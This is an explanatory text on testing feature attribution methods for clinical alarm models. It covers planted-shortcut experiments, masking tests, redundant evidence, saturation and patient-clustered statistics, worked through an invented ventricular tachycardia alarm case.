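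Yilun Zhou, Serena Booth and colleagues (2022) addressed another weakness of such experiments in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* A model with a planted shortcut may still use some of the original evidence, so the experimenter can't be sure how much importance an attribution method should give the shortcut. They reassigned the labels to weaken their link with the original content, then altered each input according to its new label. A model can be highly accurate on this data only by using the alteration. They tested saliency maps, attention weights and rationales (the passages a text model selects as its evidence), and found that the methods often failed to attribute importance correctly.

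Researchers can also use planted faults to check the deletion test and similar tests. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) proposes a new set of faithfulness tests and applies them to a model with a planted shortcut. A smoothed and squared version of Integrated Gradients did better than the original on these tests, which suggests that it should also reveal the shortcut better. Comparing this kind of prediction with the attribution maps shows whether a faithfulness test can be trusted.

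### Planting a fault in an alarm

The same idea could be applied to an alarm for low blood pressure. Suppose a research group has recordings of 2,000 true alarms and 2,000 false ones. Each lasts ten seconds and contains a heart trace, arterial pressure and a pulse wave from a finger sensor, at 250 readings a second. The group could proceed as follows:

1. **Plant the artefact.** Add a faint one-second ripple to the pulse wave of every true alarm. Put it at a random time in each recording, so that a method that always highlights the same place can't succeed by luck.
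2. **Train two models.** Train one on the altered recordings and its *clean twin* on the originals, with the same settings and random seed. *Clinically Informed Colour Encoding Improves the Localisation and Stability of Explanations* used matched networks in this way to isolate the effect of colour.
3. **Confirm that the model relies on the ripple.** Score new recordings with and without it.
4. **Calculate the attributions** for both models with several methods, and see which methods find the ripple.

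The third step might produce these average scores:

| Recordings | Model with planted fault | Clean twin |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms with ripple | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| The same alarms without ripple | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| False alarms without ripple | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| The same alarms with ripple | 0.85 | 0.20 |

Removing the ripple lowers the first model's score for true alarms by 0.50 and leaves the twin's unchanged. This result doesn't depend on any attribution method. It also avoids the usual doubt about replacement values, because the group can restore the original recording exactly.

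The last row is particularly useful because it covers false alarms, which Suh and colleagues' beat labels could not. Adding a ripple to a false alarm that the model had correctly scored low produces a mistake with a known cause, so the group can check whether the attribution identifies the ripple.

The ripple covers 250 of the 7,500 readings. Picking 250 readings at random would give an overlap score of about 0.02, so a score of 0.30 would be far better than chance. The group should interpret each result together with the outcome of step 3:

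| Does removing the ripple change the score? | Does the attribution highlight it? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The attribution found the fault |
| Yes | No | The attribution missed the fault |
| No | Yes | The attribution wrongly blamed the ripple |
| No | No | The attribution is right to ignore the ripple |

The clean twin should give the fourth result. If the first model also gives it, that model never learned the shortcut, and the group needs to try a stronger ripple.

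Clinicians who don't know about the ripple could then look at maps from both models and say which they would allow on their ward. They might see something strange in the pulse wave and approve the model anyway, as in the 2020 image study.

In a second version of the experiment, the group could plant a rhythm by speeding up the recordings of true alarms by 3 per cent, so that a heart rate of 100 becomes 103. Returning the recordings to normal speed would reveal whether the model relied on the change, but most heat maps could not show that reliance.

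### Easy and subtle shortcuts

Finding the ripple is an easy test for a method because the ripple is short, confined to one signal and a perfect predictor of a true alarm, and the group knows where to look. Natural shortcuts are often weaker and mixed with real evidence. For example, inspired oxygen can reflect an anaesthetist's concern and also affect the patient directly.

The group could make the test harder by adding the ripple to 60 per cent of true alarms and 40 per cent of false ones. The ripple alone would then predict the verdict correctly only 60 per cent of the time, and the model would probably rely on it less. Repeating the experiment with different percentages and fainter ripples would show when each attribution method stops finding the fault. It wouldn't show whether the methods can find other kinds of shortcut, such as one spread across several signals.

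The result also comes from a model with a planted fault, not the model a hospital would use. Ismail and colleagues found that the type of network strongly affects the quality of attributions, so the test model should at least have the same design and training procedure as the hospital's model. A failure is more informative than a pass, because if a method misses a strong shortcut in a network of the same design, a developer has little reason to trust it to find a weak one.

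Agreement with clinicians can't replace these tests, because a program that highlighted the tallest parts of an ECG could match cardiologists' judgements while ignoring the network's weights. It would produce the same map for the model with the planted fault and for its fault-free counterpart, so comparing the two maps would show that the program doesn't respond to the fault.

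## Finding the fault in a ventricular tachycardia alarm

A hospital that investigates one of its own alarms has a score, an attribution and some clinicians who disagree with the attribution, but no planted fault to look for. The invented case below shows how to find out whether the score, the attribution or the clinicians' judgement is wrong.

A bedside monitor signals ventricular tachycardia, and an alarm model takes as input the last ten seconds of three signals: one ECG lead, the pulse wave from a finger oximeter, and arterial pressure. Dividing each signal into one-second windows gives 30 cells. The model scores the alarm 0.90, which means it is probably genuine. The clinicians agree that it is genuine and settle on eight cells as the evidence. Most of the eight cells that the attribution ranks highest are not among the clinicians' eight.

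| Signal | Clinicians' cells | Attribution's top cells |
|---|---|---|
| ECG | Seconds 5–8 (eight ventricular beats at 120 a minute) | None |
| Arterial pressure | Seconds 6–9 (weak pulse) | Second 8 |
| Oximeter | None | Seconds 4–10 |

The clinicians' choice is conventional. Five ventricular beats at more than 100 a minute would have met the definition of ventricular tachycardia, and Li and colleagues note that blood pressure usually swings much less with each beat during this rhythm.

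The two sets together contain 15 cells and share one, so the overlap score is 0.07. Eight cells picked at random would score 0.16 on average, and 29 per cent of random picks would share one cell or none. The attribution therefore did no better than random picks at finding the clinicians' cells, but one strip is no reason to think it systematically avoids them.

### Checking the label and the attribution

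The clinicians' label should be checked first, because every later test assumes that their eight cells are correct. A second reader who did not help choose those cells should mark the same strip. She should see only the ten seconds that the model received, so that what happened after the alarm can't influence her. If she marks eight cells and six match, the overlap is 0.60, far above chance, and the investigation can continue. If only two match, it should stop, because the readers don't agree on what evidence the attribution should have found.

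Once she has finished, the team can show her the seven oximeter cells without saying where they came from, and ask whether they support the alarm. She might say that the pulse is visibly weak there, but that she left it unmarked because the arterial trace shows the same thing more clearly. In that case the label was incomplete, and the clinicians should mark the strip again. Or she might be unable to tell whether the oximeter trace shows a weak pulse or a loose sensor.

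The attribution needs repeating too. Exact Shapley values for 30 cells would require more than a billion masked strips, so software estimates them from random samples, and a different random seed can give a different top eight. *TempShap* (Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues, 2026) reduces this variation by restoring the masked cells in a random order and then in the reverse order. If two cells duplicate each other, the one restored first gets most of the credit, so reversing the order gives most of it to the other. Each order takes 31 model runs here, so 100 pairs take 6,200. The team could repeat this estimate with 20 seeds and count how often each cell reaches the top eight.

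Only the sampling should change between repeats. Retraining the alarm model with a new seed would produce a different model, which might not score this strip 0.90.

Next, the team should repeat the attribution with other replacement values, and on a copy of the model with random weights. If the oximeter cells rank highest only when the replacement values are zeros, the attribution may mostly show how the model reacts to a flat line. If the same cells rank highest with every seed and replacement, and the pattern disappears when the weights are random, the attribution is stable and depends on the model, but it could still be wrong about what the model uses.

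### Masking both sets directly

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) gives a reason not to settle the matter with more attributions. Its theorem covers methods, such as Shapley values and Integrated Gradients, whose attributions add up to the difference between the model's scores for the input and the baseline, and which treat inputs separately when the model does. For models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, users of these methods can't in general do better than random guessing when they infer how the score responds to a change in one input.

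To see why, suppose a model's only input is pressure, and it scores 0.70 at 60 mmHg and 0.30 at the baseline of 80. The attribution has to be 0.40 whether the score rises steadily as pressure falls from 80 to 60 or jumps at 75 and stays flat below that. But raising the pressure from 60 to 65 would lower the score by 0.10 in the first case and not at all in the second. The theorem concerns what can go wrong across all such models, so a particular attribution may still be right. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model repeatedly on changed inputs chosen to answer the question at hand.

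The test should show whether the score depends on the clinicians' cells, the attribution's cells, both or neither. The best replacement for these cells is normal signal from earlier in the same patient's recording. Li and colleagues collected 20 normal beats per patient this way to help recognise abnormal ones, and used three measures of signal quality to exclude noisy stretches. They assumed that the rhythm before the alarm was normal, but a clinician should check this. The team should take all three signals from the same earlier moment, so that each pulse follows its heartbeat at the right delay, and repeat the test with several such moments.

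The team should also mask all 30 cells and check the score. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, point out that if even an uninformative input leads to the same decision, it is hard to say which part of the real input was responsible. Suppose the fully masked strip scores 0.15, so the original signals account for most of the score. The table shows four results the team might then get.

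| Clinicians' cells masked | Attribution's cells masked | Both masked | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.23 | The attribution is wrong about the model |
| 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.28 | The attribution is right, and the model uses something unexpected |
| 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.22 | Either set is enough to keep the score high |
| 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 | The evidence is elsewhere, or the score is saturated |

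The overlap score is 0.07 in every row.

In the first row, the model relies on what the clinicians marked, but the attribution misses it. The hospital should change the attribution method, not the model. Any replacement should pass the same test on other strips before anyone uses it.

The second row supports the attribution, but the replacement could be misleading. Li and colleagues' system dismisses an alarm as false if *any* signal shows regular activity, because a patient in a life-threatening rhythm is unlikely to have a regular pulse. A network trained on similar alarms could learn the same rule. Inserting seven seconds of regular pulses into the oximeter trace would then lower the score even if nothing in the original trace had raised it.

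The team could check this by filling the same cells with oximeter signal from other patients' genuine alarms. If the score stays near 0.90, the model was probably responding to the absence of a regular pulse, which is medically reasonable. If the score falls again, the model was responding to something more specific in the original trace.

### A shortcut or an overlooked sign

Suppose it does fall again, and a closer look shows a faint ripple on a weakened pulse wave. The weak pulse could be a real sign of tachycardia, since a heart that beats too fast has less time to fill. The ripple could be electrical interference, which Papastathopoulos-Katsaros and colleagues list among the causes of false alarms. Interference could still predict genuine alarms in the training data if it came from the monitors on a ward with unusually sick patients.

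The attribution's cells begin in second 4, but the fast beats don't begin until second 5. If masking second 4 alone causes most of the fall, the model can't be relying mainly on a pulse that the fast beats weakened.

A better test uses strips in which the cue and the rhythm come apart. The team needs recordings of ventricular tachycardia without the ripple, and recordings with the ripple but no ventricular tachycardia. It could find them in the archive, or make them by adding and removing the ripple, as in the planted-fault experiment. The average scores might be:

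| Rhythm | Ripple present | Ripple absent |
|---|---|---|
| Ventricular tachycardia | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| Another rhythm | 0.85 | 0.10 |

This model relies more on the ripple than on the rhythm. It would let through false alarms with the ripple and might silence genuine ones without it. The team should repeat the test using the weak pulse instead of the ripple, because the two occurred together in the original strip.

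The scores show what the model uses, but not whether the cue is evidence of the patient's condition. To find that out, the team has to compare how often alarms with and without the cue turn out to be genuine, at the original hospital and at other hospitals.

| Where | Genuine, with cue | Genuine, without cue |
|---|---|---|
| Original hospital | 60% | 20% |
| Another hospital, if the cue is a shortcut | 29% | 28% |
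| Another hospital, if the cue is a real sign | 55% | 22% |

The comparison should include different makes of monitor within one hospital and the same make in different hospitals. Otherwise the team could mistake a quirk of the equipment for a difference between patients. VTaC, the public collection of ventricular tachycardia alarms, offers some scope for this. Its introductory paper, *VTaC*, reports two American hospitals, but Farayola and colleagues report three.

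Neither result is conclusive. A shortcut that exists in every hospital would keep predicting genuine alarms, and a real sign could seem useless where the monitors filter it out. A plausible mechanism therefore still matters, and clinicians can help most with that. If several cardiologists see the weak pulse and agree that it is meaningful, the original label should change.

A model can rely too heavily even on a real sign. If it scores ventricular tachycardia 0.35 whenever the finger pulse looks normal, it needs retraining, because some patients keep a good pulse during the first few seconds of the arrhythmia.

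### Redundant evidence

In the third row of masking results, each set looks unimportant when the team masks it alone, but masking both lowers the score to 0.22. The model can reach the same answer from either the ECG and arterial pressure or the oximeter, so masking one set at a time is misleading, as it was for the two low pressures in the toy alarm.

This is probably common, because the three signals record the same heartbeats. Mousavi and colleagues trained networks on each signal separately and tested them on 124 ventricular tachycardia alarms.

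| Signals | Genuine alarms recognised | False alarms recognised |
|---|---|---|
| ECG only | 93.75% | 93.92% |
| Arterial pressure only | 81.25% | 75.68% |
| Oximeter only | 100% | 50% |
| All three | 93.75% | 95.49% |

Only 18 of the alarms were genuine, so the figures in the first column are imprecise. Still, adding the other two signals to the ECG made little difference, which suggests that much of their evidence was already in the ECG. The combined network averages the features from the three separate networks, so masking one signal leaves the contributions of the other two intact.

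Zhao and colleagues measured how much masking inputs one at a time understates the importance of redundant inputs. They gave a forecasting network two noisy copies of the same signal and calculated how much its error grew when they masked both. Masking each copy separately accounted for only 50 per cent of this joint effect when the copies had a correlation of 0.98, and 42 per cent when the correlation was 0.80. Shapley values accounted for 104 and 109 per cent, respectively.

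One would expect the figure of 50 per cent from a network that averages the two copies. If the right answer is 1 and the masked value is 0, masking both copies changes the forecast from 1 to 0, a squared error of 1. Masking only one changes the forecast to 0.5, a squared error of 0.25. The effects of masking each copy separately add up to 0.5, half the effect of masking both.

*MinShap* (2026) makes the related point that a feature can contribute substantially to a prediction and still be redundant, because other features contain the same information. A high attribution for an oximeter cell can therefore be correct even if masking the cell doesn't change the prediction.

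The attribution may still be incomplete. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) argues that a reliable method should not arbitrarily favour one of two features that carry the same information, and here seven of the top eight places went to the oximeter. The team should look further down the ranking before deciding that the method is at fault. If the clinicians' other seven cells are in places 9 to 15, the overlap was low largely because the comparison stopped at eight.

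Carter and colleagues' method finds redundant sets whose locations aren't known in advance. It repeatedly masks the cell whose loss lowers the score least, until every cell is masked. It then restores cells in reverse order until the score is high enough for the original decision. The restored cells form a *sufficient input subset*, meaning they support the decision with everything else masked. The method sets these cells aside and searches the rest for another such subset, stopping when the remaining cells can no longer support the decision.

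The first search of a 30-cell strip takes 30 + 29 + … + 1 = 465 model runs, which is easily manageable. If the search returned one subset from the ECG and another from the oximeter, that would confirm that the clinicians and the attribution were each partly right.

Sometimes masking *either* set causes a large fall, say to 0.30 for the clinicians' cells and 0.28 for the attribution's. The two sets share one cell, the arterial pressure in second 8, so the team should mask that alone first. If that cell isn't responsible, the model may be combining the two sets. For example, it might measure the delay between each heartbeat on the ECG and the pulse at the finger, which can't be calculated from either signal alone. *Assessing high-order effects in feature importance via predictability decomposition* (2024) calls this kind of joint effect *synergy*, and separates it from redundancy and from what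 each feature contributes alone. In that case, the attribution and the clinicians each picked out only one of the two signals involved.

### When masking changes little

In the fourth row, masking 15 of the 30 cells barely changes the score. This is not unusual. Baer and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of 16 ways to replace masked values, in which at most 60 per cent of examples changed class on most data sets.

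One explanation is saturation. A score can't rise above 1, so a model with far more evidence than it needs may lose much of it and still score close to 1. *Log-odds* make such losses visible:

log-odds = ln [p / (1 − p)]

Suppose masking lowers the model's score from 0.999 to 0.99. The score falls by only 0.009, but the odds fall about tenfold, from 999:1 to 99:1. The same tenfold fall in odds would take a score of 0.90 down to 0.47.

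Using log-odds doesn't change the conclusion here. Masking everything lowers them from 2.20 to −1.73, and masking the two sets lowers them only to 1.73, about 12 per cent of the way. The team should next mask the other 15 cells and keep the two sets. A large fall would mean that the evidence was in those 15 cells, perhaps in slower ventricular beats before second 5. If the score stays high again, either part of the strip is enough on its own to keep it high, and the explanation is again redundant evidence.

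Measuring the output in log-odds can't reveal saturation inside the network. Suppose a model counts ventricular beats and ignores any after the fifth. Masking one second of this strip removes two of the eight beats, but six remain, so the output doesn't change in any units. The only remedy is to mask more cells together.

### From one strip to many alarms

One strip can't show how the model or the attribution method usually behaves. The model might use the ECG for most patients and the oximeter when the ECG is noisy. The team may also have noticed this strip because its attribution looked odd, which would make it a poor guide to the other strips.

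A proper study would choose the alarms by a fixed rule before anyone sees the attributions. It could use version 1.1 of VTaC (Lehman, Moody and colleagues, 2026) and exclude patients whose alarms the model trained on. Including only alarms with all three signals would make the sample less typical. In the data Mousavi and colleagues used, 26 per cent of all ventricular tachycardia alarms were genuine, compared with 15 per cent of those with all three signals.

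Two readers would mark each strip, and the team would run the same masking tests on every strip. The team should decide beforehand what counts as a large fall. One reasonable rule is a fall of more than half the distance in log-odds between the intact strip and the fully masked one, which in the example means from 0.90 to below 0.56.

**Matched random masks.** Masking any eight cells may lower the score a little, so the team needs a control. A *matched random mask* has the same number of cells from each signal, in runs of the same length, but at random times. If masking the attribution's cells lowers the log-odds by 3.04 and the matched masks lower them by 0.60 on average, the excess is 2.44.

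Long runs are difficult to match because a run of seven fits into ten windows in only four positions, and the three alternatives to the attribution's own run each overlap it by at least four windows. The team could use shorter windows or test only the top three or four cells. It could also use masks from other patients' attributions. If those masks work as well as the patient's own, the method is finding places that usually matter, and its results depend little on the particular alarm.

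Baer and colleagues found that a deletion test can work for one class and fail for the other, so the team should analyse genuine and false alarms separately. If the model correctly gives a false alarm a score of 0.10, filling cells with normal heartbeats can't lower the score much further, so no cell would appear important.

For these alarms, the team should try to raise the score. Li and colleagues also collected 20 ventricular beats from patients with genuine episodes, and the team could replace the cells under test with beats like these. If the score rises much more than it does with matched random masks, the original cells were helping to keep it low. Ventricular beats differ considerably between patients, so the team should try several. The team should report separate results for genuine alarms that the model wrongly silenced and false alarms that it let through, since hospitals most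 want to understand these mistakes.

**Intervals by patient.** VTaC contains up to five alarms per patient, according to Farayola and colleagues, and one patient's alarms tend to look alike. Suppose the team has 200 genuine alarms from 40 patients, five each, and the results for any two alarms from the same patient have a correlation of 0.6. The variance of the average is then larger than for independent alarms by a factor of

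1 + (5 − 1) × 0.6 = 3.4

so the 200 alarms are worth about 59 independent ones. If the average excess is 0.30 with a standard deviation of 1.5, treating the alarms as independent gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.51. Allowing for repeated patients widens it to between −0.08 and 0.68, which includes no effect. In practice, the team can draw 40 patients at random with replacement, keep all their alarms, recalculate the average, and repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95 per cent of the averages forms the interval.

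The study should report how often each masking result occurs, by hospital and make of monitor. If the attribution misses the model's evidence in most genuine alarms, the attribution method needs replacing. If the model relies on unexpected cells at only one hospital, investigators should first suspect a shortcut.

### Where the procedure can still fail

The results of masking tests depend on the replacement values, even when those values look realistic. In Zhao and colleagues' forecasting experiments, ranking cells by Shapley value beat ranking them by one-at-a-time masking in 26 of 27 runs of a deletion test that filled the gaps with averages. The advantage did not persist when the gaps were filled with values predicted from the remaining data. If two sensible replacements lead investigators to different conclusions, they have not yet found the fault.

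A deletion test can also disagree with a correct label. In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) created eight sets of artificial signals with the distinguishing feature in a known place. In seven of the eight sets, attributions located the feature better for the class in which it was stronger or longer. But attributions for the other class scored better on the deletion test in six of the eight. Across individual examples, the average correlation between the two measures ranged only from −0.18 to 0.29.

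The researchers point out that a model may legitimately need only part of a feature, such as the point where a signal changes level. An attribution that correctly highlighted only that part would have a low overlap score, even if the label and model were both sound. Someone who suspected this could check by masking that part alone.

The test for shortcuts requires someone to name the cue. If the attribution highlights seven seconds of oximeter signal in which nobody can see anything unusual, the team can confirm that the model depends on them but can't look for strips in which the cue or the rhythm appears without the other. The team could still test the model at another hospital, where a fall in accuracy would be a warning even if the cause remained unknown.
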